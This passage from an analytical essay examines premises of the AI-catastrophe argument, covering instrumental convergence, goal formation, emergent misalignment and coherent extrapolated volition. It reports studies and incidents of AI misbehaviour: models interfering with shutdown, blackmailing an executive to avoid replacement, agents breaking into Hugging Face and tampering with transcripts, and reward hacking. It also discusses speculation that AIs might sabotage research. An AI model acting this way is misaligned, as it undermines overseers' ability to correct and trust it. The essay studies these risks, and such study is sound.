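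The most important of Thorstad's five objections to the theorems is that they establish the wrong thing. Turner and colleagues show that many goals favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which is very different from a willingness to disempower humanity. Defenders of P4 have to concede this, at least for the existing theorems.

He also objects that the theorems leave out the designers. At most, the theorems show that designers have to use some judgement, which they would do anyway. Bales and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that developers who use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can reward the wrong behaviour by accident. One system learned to steer a boat in circles to collect points when its designers wanted it to win the race. Designers with good intentions may therefore still produce a system with bad goals, though mistakes of this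 kind don't make its goals random.

Thorstad objects that the models describe "wise fools", agents clever enough to defeat humanity but with minds too simple to represent the reasons against it. This objection is less convincing against the 2022 result, which covers many kinds of decision-making and doesn't require a simple mind. He adds that some of the modelled threats have easy technical fixes, and that the theorems assume agents with little moral understanding or motivation, although existing systems already reproduce many human moral judgements. The theorems can't settle whether a very intelligent system would also act on such judgements, because that depends on its final goals.

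### Shutdown tests and blackmail

Experiments on current systems have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They study real trained agents, but in artificial situations, and the agents are much less capable than those P4 is about.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down before the model could finish. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Later that year, Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* reported that newer models also interfered, up to 97 percent of the time.

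There are at least three explanations. The models may have avoided shutdown because it would have stopped them from finishing the task, as P4 predicts. They may have been unsure whether to prioritize the instruction to complete all the problems or the one to allow the shutdown. Or training may have rewarded them for getting around obstacles, a possibility Palisade itself raised. A model with that habit would interfere with the shutdown without considering its own survival.

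Some of the evidence favours the second explanation. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment, and the models they tested stopped resisting when told clearly that the shutdown took priority over the task. However, Palisade also found that models resisted more when the prompt made shutdown sound like a threat to their existence, for example by telling them they would never run again. Confusion about instructions doesn't obviously explain that, though role-play might, because stories about AI in the training data often include machines that fight to survive.

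Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models from several developers. Each model worked for a fictional company, with a harmless business goal and access to company email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

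Anthropic then varied the scenario. A threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction could each lead to harmful behaviour on its own. When neither was present, the models had no reason to act harmfully and didn't. Direct instructions not to behave this way reduced the harmful behaviour but didn't eliminate it. These variations are better evidence for P4 than the headline rates because they suggest that the models responded to threats to their operation or goals.

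The high rates come from a scenario that Anthropic designed to leave few alternatives to blackmail. A model that noticed how neatly the affair and the threat fitted together might have just continued the story. To check this, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This is evidence against role-play for an audience, but it isn't conclusive, since the beliefs a model writes down may not determine its behaviour. Anthropic knew of no case of such blackmail in real use.

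### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened outside any fictional scenario. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part and gained unauthorised access. The attack might therefore look like the clearest case so far of AI systems seeking power.

METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning and came to the more limited conclusion that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by interest in how the evaluation's scoring program worked, more than by a wish to steal the answers. On this reading, the agents wanted access because it would help them with their tests. That fits P4's claim about pursuit, since they pursued a means that was useful for their task. It doesn't show that they wanted lasting control of anything, or that they would have continued once they had what they needed.

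Training that rewards high scores explains the attack at least as well. It could teach agents to find out how scoring works, and agents with that habit might look for the scorer wherever they could reach it. They would then resemble one another because they had the same training, not because agents with different goals converge on the same means. METR also had to infer motives partly from what the agents wrote, and these agents had tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

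A better test of P4 would vary the goal and the usefulness of survival separately. Researchers could adapt Palisade's experiment by telling a model that another copy will finish the remaining problems if it shuts down. A model that resists shutdown only to get the task finished should then stop resisting, while one that resists out of a habit of removing obstacles, or because it is acting out a story about survival, should resist about as much as before. Researchers could repeat this with very different tasks and with models from companies that train them differently. If resistance appeared only when staying on helped with the task, it would be much stronger evidence of instrumental convergence than any rate of blackmail in a single scenario.

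## What goals an AI would have after improving itself

An AI that gathers resources threatens people only if its final goals don't include their welfare. The premise of unsuitable goals (P5) is that a greatly improved AI would by default have such goals. Nobody can examine such an AI yet, so anyone who accepts or rejects P5 has to extrapolate from the values of today's models to those of a far more capable successor.

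Hanson thinks it matters more that machines obey the law than that they share human values. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers answers that people may have little to offer machines far more powerful than themselves, and that such machines may have little reason to respect human law unless their values give them one.

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent machine would want. If its designers can reliably set its goal, it will pursue the goal they chose. If it is an emulation of a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. If neither applies, we can still predict some of the means it would seek for instrumental reasons, but not what it would use them for. Language models fit the first two descriptions only in part. Developers choose how to train them but can't set their goals directly, and the models learn from human writing but aren't copies of any person.

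### What the orthogonality thesis claims

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows a few exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. To show how strange a goal can be, he borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still plan very well to satisfy it.

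The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. A superintelligent machine could want only to count grains of sand, or it could care about human welfare. The thesis therefore removes one objection to P5, that great intelligence guarantees good goals, but it gives no reason to expect bad ones.

P5 depends on a further claim about which goals developers are likely to produce. Bostrom suggests that it is probably easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi than one with human-like values. This is plausible if programmers write down the machine's goal, but much less plausible for language models, since they learn a great deal about human values from their training text and it isn't clear how anyone would train one to care only about pi.

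The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects human intentions, technical limits and training data to constrain the goals of future systems. Bales and colleagues discuss his point and add that anyone with strong reasons to think AI goals could still be essentially arbitrary should state those reasons more clearly.

### Hume, Kant and a morality explosion

Some philosophers would reject P5 because they think a sufficiently rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Chalmers traces the disagreement to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. On the Humean view, values are independent of rationality, so a system could have any goals, however rational it was. Kantians hold that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also be a "morality explosion".

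P5 would then be false only if greater intelligence brings the kind of rationality Kant had in mind, this rationality reveals moral truths, and those truths motivate the machine to act. Bostrom points out that each step could fail. A machine might be extremely intelligent without forming the relevant moral beliefs, or form them but have other desires strong enough to override them.

The moral truths would also have to favour people. Chalmers notes that if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity, replacing humans with machines would arguably be objectively good. A perfectly moral machine that accepted this argument would be a catastrophe for humanity.

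As Bales and colleagues describe their argument, Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for skill at achieving goals. But they argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that let it reflect on its goals and change them. Such a mind, they say, would seek ethical coherence and might not keep its original goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such moral transformation. The claim that only a reflective AI could be dangerous is also doubtful. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed skill at computer security, and it is hard to see how reflecting on their goals would have made them better at it.

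Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He also observes that writers on AI usually assume a design that keeps values separate from reasoning, but that not every AI need have one. Language models don't obviously have one, since the same training shapes their reasoning and their values. Even if Hume was right that intelligence doesn't require any particular values, training that makes a model more intelligent could change its values, for better or worse.

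### Four points at which goals can change

An AI can have the wrong goals from the start because training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an example of this problem, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped the AI open more chests. The researchers then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

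Suppose the intended goal settles ten yes-or-no questions about what to do, and the training cases test only seven of them. Eight goals (2 × 2 × 2) then fit the training equally well, and only one is the intended goal. Training may favour some of those goals over others, so the chance of getting the intended one isn't necessarily one in eight.

Salib gives three reasons to expect an AI to learn a goal other than the intended one. First, early rewards are likely to reinforce a goal that merely accompanies the intended one, and later training builds on it. Second, concrete goals are easier to plan around than abstract ones, just as people plan their mornings around food rather than their number of descendants. Third, developers discard systems that visibly chase the reward itself. These reasons are plausible for systems that learn mainly from rewards, but weaker for language models, which learn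 many abstract concepts from text before they receive any rewards.

Goals that led to the same behaviour in familiar situations can lead to different behaviour in new ones, and a more capable AI meets new situations because it can do more. For example, an AI that wants to please its supervisors and an AI that wants to help them will behave alike as long as neither can deceive anyone. Once they can, the two goals lead to different actions. The good behaviour of weaker models is therefore poor evidence of how a successor will behave when it has options they never had.

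An AI might also reflect on its goals and revise them. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that an AI would probably want to change itself, but denies that people would necessarily like the changes. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined needn't become kinder. Reflection has to start from standards the AI already has. An AI that wanted to help people but misunderstood how would have a reason to correct its mistake, while an AI that wanted only keys would not.

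Finally, each generation of AI has to pass its goals on to the next. Chalmers warns that values people approve of may not survive to AI++. In a crisis, an AI might need a powerful successor before it has time to get the successor's values right, and any improvement can have unforeseen effects.

Small risks of this kind accumulate. Suppose an explosion takes 49 generations, as in the earlier example of a hundredfold gain. If each generation has an independent 99 percent chance of passing on its goals, the original goals have a 61 percent chance of lasting to the end. At 90 percent, the chance is about 0.6 percent. More capable AIs might be better at passing on goals, which would improve these odds. They might also repair an earlier mistake, but only if their altered goals gave them a reason to.

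### Would an AI risk building its successor?

Bostrom considers preserving its goals an even more basic motive for a software agent than survival. If he is right, the first AI to control its own development might try to keep its goals throughout an intelligence explosion. This would help people if developers got those goals right, but otherwise the AI would have a reason to resist correction.

But an AI could want to preserve its goals without knowing how. Salib argues that it would then have a good reason not to improve itself, because a more capable successor would threaten it for the same reasons that a more capable AI threatens people. He imagines AI1, whose makers rewarded it for producing paperclips, deciding whether to build the more capable AI2. Each of its options has a problem:

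- AI1 could give AI2 a copy of its objective function, the formula that scored AI1 in training. If the formula counts only the paperclips a system makes itself, AI2 becomes a stronger competitor for the same metal.
- The two could share a single score. But AI1 may have learned to value bending metal, and AI2 may learn to value casting it. AI2 would then make more paperclips and still be a disaster by AI1's standards.
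- AI1 could try to copy what it actually values. Those values are spread over billions of parameters in a form it can't read.
- It could make exact copies of itself. A copy that wants to bend as much metal as possible itself is a rival, and large groups often behave in ways that don't match their members' goals.
- It could move to faster hardware. This improves it less, might require a chip factory that people would notice, and could still give it new priorities.

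An obvious reply is that AI1 could change itself in small steps and reverse any step that altered its goals. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib answers that the altered AI would want to keep its new goals, so it wouldn't reverse the change.

Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving AI, and aligning the improved AI with its own goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can understand why a misaligned machine is dangerous, few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment were easier than improving AI, progress would not level off, but people would probably solve alignment soon too.

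Salib makes a good case that self-improvement is risky for an AI, but the risk can be worth taking. Suppose AI2 would achieve g times as much as AI1 if it shared AI1's goal, and nothing toward that goal if it didn't. If q is the chance that AI2 shares the goal, building it is better on average than never improving whenever q × g is greater than 1. With a hundredfold gain, a chance of just over 1 percent is enough. AI1 might do better still by waiting until it had solved alignment, but waiting is less attractive if people or other AIs might build a rival first. Salib's conclusion therefore holds best for an AI that dislikes risk, can wait safely, or has a goal for which much greater ability is of little use.

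Salib's argument is also much weaker when people direct the improvement loop. He acknowledges that people could push AI past the human level themselves, for example by letting millions of human-level systems work together. He also excludes tool-like systems that have no model of their own goals from his argument. People mostly direct the loop that Chan and colleagues describe, since companies decide what to build and assign the research to AI systems. Salib reports that GPT-4 could already explain why an AI should fear a more capable successor, so newer models probably don't keep doing this research out of ignorance of the argument. They may lack stable goals of their own, or have them but not act on them.

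Salib suggests that AIs might go further and cooperate to hold back human researchers by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or producing misleading results. This could slow even a self-improvement loop that people control. But the AIs would need lasting goals of their own and would have to coordinate and avoid detection.

Chalmers counts an AI's refusal to build successors among the defeaters. He also proposes that developers could deliberately give the first advanced AIs a strong aversion to creating further systems, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next.

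An AI's tendency to preserve its goals also matters less while people run the self-improvement loop. Developers can correct one generation's flaws when they train the next, although each round of training could also introduce new mistakes. P5 then depends mainly on how well training gives a model the intended goals.

### Do language models have coherent values?

A language model might have no goals stable enough to extrapolate. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, repeating the questions and switching the order of the options. Then they looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of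 three outcomes. The largest models produced them less than 1 percent of the time.

They also gave each outcome x an average utility μ_x and a spread σ_x, and modelled the probability that a model prefers x to y as

Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both spreads are 1 and x's average is one point higher, for example, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time. This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow, and they report cases in which models valued AIs above people.

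The results show that large models can rank outcomes consistently, but the models only had to answer "A" or "B", and their answers had no consequences. A model could give consistent answers because it had learned how a certain kind of person would rank the outcomes, without using that ranking to guide its actions. To extend the finding to a far more capable successor, you have to assume that stated preferences will come to control behaviour, and even then the successor's values needn't be bad just because they are consistent.

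Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail consistently or at random. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias, while one whose answers scatter also has variance. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and safety, with at least 30 attempts for most questions.

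The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple optimisation procedure. Increasing size reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

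A model can become less erratic even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose an improvement reduces squared bias from 5 to 0.5 and variance from 5 to 1.5. Incoherence rises from 50 to 75 percent, even though both kinds of error are much smaller. Averaging several attempts can also reduce variance, although Hägele and colleagues note that this is often impossible with real actions, which can't be undone.

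A more serious limitation is that Hägele and colleagues used tasks with correct answers, and they believe the training objectives for those tasks were not meaningfully wrong. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as the other errors shrink. P5 is largely about that case. The results are a reason to doubt that the models of 2025 would steadily pursue a bad goal through a long task, but weak evidence about a much more capable system with a badly chosen objective.

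Both studies can be right. Mazeika and colleagues combined many short answers, which averages out much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. A model might have steady preferences on average and still act erratically during a long task.

### How training changes a model's values

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a narrow change in training can affect a model's behaviour in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o then behaved harmfully about 20 percent of the time on unrelated prompts, and GPT-4.1 did so about 50 percent of the time. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

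The effect also occurs in models other than OpenAI's and with training data other than code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate only to between 20 and 25 percent.

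Other researchers have found a possible mechanism. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that, in a smaller model, misalignment corresponded to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Adding that direction to a well-behaved model caused misalignment in up to half of its responses, and removing it from a misaligned model restored good behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites findings that training on different harmful datasets produces nearly the same direction. It also cites an argument that models learn the broad change because it is easier to learn than a narrow one.

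This supports the concern that a small flaw in training can spread well beyond the training cases. It also gives some hope that good conduct might spread in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues found something similar when they retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. Its political biases decreased, including in new scenarios.

The misalignment experiments used deliberately harmful data and measured how often a model gave bad answers, not whether it had a lasting goal. They also don't show whether the change would survive the training of a successor. They are stronger evidence that developers can't yet predict what values training will produce than they are for P5's claim that those values will by default be bad for people.

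Emergent misalignment can also arise without harmful data. *Knowingly Wrong* cites experiments in which it arose after models learned to reward hack, which means earning a high score by cheating. Some of these experiments used the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use for their products. Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that after remedies such as diluting the bad data with other examples or training further on harmless ones, a model can pass general tests but still be misaligned on prompts that resemble its original training.

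This could be a particular problem for companies that use AI to build AI. Suppose a model learns to cheat while training on programming tasks, and its developers then apply one of these remedies. The model might pass their general tests and be used for AI research, much of which is programming. The old behaviour could return while the model was helping to train its successor.

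## Extrapolating human values as a target for AI

Developers who could give an AI exactly the goal they wanted would still have to decide what that goal should be. According to P6, nobody will have an adequate statement of what people want by the time it matters. The usual argument for this starts from Yudkowsky's claims that human values are complex and fragile.

### Why a list of good things might not be enough

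MIRI measures complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. A short program can print a million digits of pi, but Yudkowsky thinks no short program captures what people want.

Yudkowsky compares fragile values to a phone number, which is useless if one digit is wrong. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he also imagines human psychology as a sum of 245 components. An AI given rough versions of only the first ten would completely disregard the other 235. For example, it might take away people's liberty to keep them safe.

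The fragility claim is the more doubtful of the two. If value has ten parts that add up, leaving one out loses about a tenth of the total, but if the parts multiply, leaving one out can lose everything. The damage also depends on how much power the AI has. A company that pursues only profit ignores most of what people value, but it has to deal with customers, courts and rivals who care about the rest.

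Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, support the complexity claim with a thought experiment. An unstoppable genie will return in fifty years, and you must then give it moral principles that it will enforce exactly as stated throughout the universe. If you ask for as much pleasure as possible, it might fill space with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience. If you ask for as little suffering as possible, it might painlessly kill everyone. If you ask it to satisfy people's desires, it might rewire them to want only to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they can't show that every moral theory would fail this way, and they list more than a dozen that they didn't test.

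Muehlhauser and Helm also argue from psychology that people don't know their own values well. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed each man his chosen photograph, sometimes secretly swapped for the other one, and asked him to explain his choice. Very few men noticed the swap. Some said they liked the woman's smile, although the woman they had chosen looked solemn. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite experiments in which faint smells changed moral judgements, but psychologists have had trouble repeating many findings of that kind.

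The photograph experiment is good evidence that people can't reliably report what they want, but weaker evidence that what they want is complicated. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves suggest that the brain may have one system that values things out of habit and another that values them in pursuit of goals. The goal-directed system might contain fairly consistent preferences that habit obscures, in which case human values could be simpler than human behaviour.

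### One chance to set the target

A bad statement of human values would do limited harm if people could keep correcting it. The genie allows no corrections, and Muehlhauser and Helm think a self-improving AI might not allow them either. They want developers to decide its goals before it improves beyond their control, because afterwards it would have a reason to protect whatever goals it had.

An intelligence explosion would also leave less time to work out the answer. If AI progress sped up tenfold and moral philosophy did not, philosophers would have five years to do what they might otherwise have done in fifty. AI could speed up philosophy too, but people would have to decide whether to trust its conclusions on questions they had failed to answer themselves. The deadline is less strict if people keep control of the self-improvement loop, because they can revise the target with each generation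 of AI.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's solution is to have the AI work out what people want, so that nobody has to write it down. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and uses "volition" for what Fred really wants, which is box B. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an attempt to work out the volition of all humanity on much harder questions.

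The AI would start by extrapolating the values of everyone alive, and its programmers' values would count for no more than anyone else's. Yudkowsky defends this by asking what advice he would give to terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a mistake. He wouldn't want them to build in their own moral principles, so he concludes that he shouldn't build in his.

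Next, the AI would model each person's mind and predict how that person's wishes would change if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had grown up further with other people. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wishes he hated nobody. If Fred would be horrified by the killing without that hatred, the AI shouldn't count his wish to kill Steve as part of his volition.

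The AI would then look for agreement. Yudkowsky gives wishes less weight if they are hard to predict, contradict each other, or are too far from a person's present views for that person to understand. He gives more weight to stronger wishes, so a firm wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 percent. It takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to make people eat it now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes.

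Where people's wishes conflict or the prediction is too uncertain, the AI should leave the options open and must not guess. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut itself down. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent. Even a clear answer need not be permanent, because people's first extrapolated wish might be to replace CEV.

He also admits that the result could be terrible. If 80 percent of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. Yudkowsky refuses to prevent this with a bill of rights, since he thinks at least three in ten of the rights he chose would be mistakes. He suggests instead that a "Last Judge" could approve or reject the predicted outcome. But he expects that even a good future would contain things that horrify us, much as interracial marriage would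 horrify an American from 1800. The judge would have to tell moral progress from disaster using the same kind of values that CEV is supposed to improve on.

### Is there a fact about what you would want?

CEV resembles full-information accounts in philosophy, according to which what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you were fully informed. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single point of view could include all the relevant information. To compare two lives fairly, you would need to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on never having known the alternatives. Someone who has lived in many cities can't know firsthand what it is like to be a devout villager who never thought of leaving. You could live one life, forget it, and then live the other, but you would still have to compare the two from memory, and your temperament at that point would affect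 the comparison.

In 1995 Connie Rosati raised a related problem. Anyone who could take in all that information would have to be very different from you. It is then unclear why that person's wishes should have any authority over your life.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an improved version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light between tiny mirrors, and it can't explain why to the present Carlsmith, who would prefer a world of happy puppies. The improved self may have discovered something precious, or it may simply have become alien. Carlsmith could check if he had a fixed goal stored in his head, but people seem to have no such thing, so he has to choose which ways of improving himself to trust. His present attitudes may be mistaken, and relying on his improved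 attitudes to make that choice would be circular. He concludes that people can't forever try to approximate an ideal self and partly have to create themselves by choosing.

These objections are strongest against distant extrapolations. Fred would clearly want box B if he knew where the diamond was, but it is much less clear what he would want after a million years of thought. An AI designing the whole future from his wishes would need to know that. Yudkowsky's rule that distant wishes should carry less weight is therefore sensible, but it means CEV offers less guidance on the questions that people can't already answer.

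### When the order of arguments matters

Extrapolation can also reach different results by different routes. Suppose Dana has no settled moral theory and will hear two arguments. The first is that everyone's happiness matters equally, so the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. The second is that people have rights that no amount of happiness can outweigh, because it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one healthy person for his organs, even to save five patients.

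If Dana hears the argument about happiness first, she finds it convincing and starts to distrust feelings that conflict with it. When she then hears about the surgeon, she attributes her horror to an evolved bias. If she hears about the surgeon first, she becomes certain that people have rights, and then rejects the argument about happiness because it would permit the killing. She hears the same arguments in both cases and makes no error of fact or logic, but she ends up with opposite views.

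An AI could try the arguments in many orders and act only on conclusions that Dana reaches in nearly all of them. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, which a powerful computer could sample. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should measure the spread of its predictions. But if Dana becomes a believer in rights in half the orders and a utilitarian in the other half, the AI has learned only that her volition is undecided. Giving some orders more weight could produce a definite answer, but someone would have to choose the weights.

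### Three people who can't agree

Even if every person had a single extrapolated volition, those volitions might not combine into one. Suppose three people have finished reflecting and rank three futures, in which humanity either preserves life much as it is now, enhances human bodies and minds, or puts its effort into settling space.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
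| Amara | Preserve | Enhance | Settle |
| Ben | Enhance | Settle | Preserve |
| Chloe | Settle | Preserve | Enhance |

Amara and Chloe prefer preserving to enhancing, Amara and Ben prefer enhancing to settling, and Ben and Chloe prefer settling to preserving. Whichever future the AI picks, two of the three people would rather have a different one. If the AI holds two votes in a row, the order decides the winner. If the first vote is between preserving and enhancing, preserving wins but then loses to settling. Preserving wins overall if the first vote is between enhancing and settling.

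Yudkowsky could reply that CEV isn't a majority vote, because it also considers how strongly people feel. Suppose each person gives 10 points to their first choice, 5 to their second and none to their third. Every future then gets 15 points. If Amara likes enhancing almost as much as preserving and gives it 9, enhancing wins with 19. But this assumes that a point represents the same strength of feeling for everyone. If Chloe's wishes are twice as strong as the others', settling wins with 25. Muehlhauser and Helm list comparing the strength of different people's desires among the known difficulties of building an AI to satisfy them.

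CEV at least has the safe option of doing nothing where there is no agreement. The three people may still agree about a great deal. If all of them would prefer any of these futures to extinction, the AI could act on that preference without resolving their other disagreements.

### Would reflection bring people together?

Some disagreements rest on factual mistakes and would disappear if people knew more. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that reflection could also make people's values diverge. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. People today may agree partly because they have done so little moral reflection. They also agree on goods such as health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose,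 so their agreement may break down once technology lets them pursue their final goals directly.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that reflection may not lead people to the same goals, whether or not there is an objective moral truth. If there is one, it may seem so strange that people who learn it won't want to act on it. Without one, nothing guides everyone to the same conclusions. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

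The comparison with walking assumes that people head off in more or less random directions. If human nature or good arguments bring them back together, long reflection need not separate them. Nobody has observed such reflection, so the comparison shows how convergence could fail, but not that it probably would.

People whose values don't converge can still make deals. Forethought gives the example of a society where most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia and a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Amara, Ben and Chloe might likewise preserve life on Earth and let others enhance themselves or settle space elsewhere, but this works only if Amara doesn't mind what happens there.

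How much the remaining disagreement matters depends on how narrow the target is. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve, and they argue that very few futures qualify. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with little suffering even among animals. They argue that it could still lose most of its possible value if, for instance, its population stayed small when a larger one would have been much better, or its people were wrong about what makes a life go well.

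In their simplest model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand reach at least 0.48. Fewer than 2 percent of futures reach even half that, 0.24. If four factors are perfect and the fifth is 0.1, the value is only 0.1. The model puts Yudkowsky's fragility claim in mathematical form, and both assume that the parts of value multiply.

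MacAskill now estimates that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is between 5 and 10 percent of what it could be. He previously put it below 1 percent, and raised it partly because of arguments like the one about deals. But falling short in this sense is very different from a catastrophe. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that, if they are right, we should prefer a gamble with a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Someone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject their way of measuring value. Even someone who accepts it needn't think that people in the common-sense utopia have suffered a disaster.

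### Easier targets

Developers could aim for less than a complete account of the good. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill recommends working towards "viatopia", a temporary state from which society could steer itself towards a near-best future. Yudkowsky similarly hopes that CEV might give humanity "emergency first aid" and leave the larger decisions to people. Both proposals need much less agreement about the ultimate goal. But someone still has to decide which conditions keep the good options open, and people with different values may disagree about that too.

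Another approach is to build an AI that is unsure what people want and therefore lets them correct it, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has long advocated. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance that people would like its plan, making it worth 10, and a 40 percent chance that they would hate it, making it worth −20. Acting at once is worth −2 on average. If the AI asks first and people judge correctly, it goes ahead only if the plan is good, so asking is worth 6 on average.

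However, the AI has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. At 95 percent confidence, acting at once is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5. If people wrongly reject a fifth of good plans, asking is worth only 7.6, and the AI does better by acting without asking. A system that defers only because it is uncertain may therefore stop deferring just when it becomes much more capable than its supervisors, and its confidence could be misplaced.

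Others think that AI has already solved much of the problem of stating human values. In an interview with Carlsmith, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that GPT-4 understands human values and can explain why it would be bad to turn the galaxy into paperclips. This is a good reply to the story of the genie who takes every instruction literally. Developers don't need a short description of human values if a model can learn a long one from human writing. Understanding values doesn't make a model act on them, but that problem concerns the goals the model acquires (P5), not whether anyone can state a better goal.

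A learned account of human values could still be inadequate for a very powerful AI. Suppose one plan in every thousand is terrible but wrongly gets a model's highest rating. An AI that considers ten plans has only about a 1 percent chance of finding one of these. An AI that searches through a million will find about a thousand, and may well choose one because of its high rating. So a model good enough to guide an assistant could be dangerous as the sole target of a superintelligence. The model is also most likely to be wrong about futures unlike anything in human writing, and people might not recognise those mistakes either.

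### Would a few constraints be enough?

To avoid a catastrophe, an AI has to leave people alive, reasonably free and able to change course, but it doesn't have to create the best possible future. People who disagree about nearly everything else may agree on this modest aim, which fits well with Yudkowsky's rule that preventing things takes less agreement than bringing them about.

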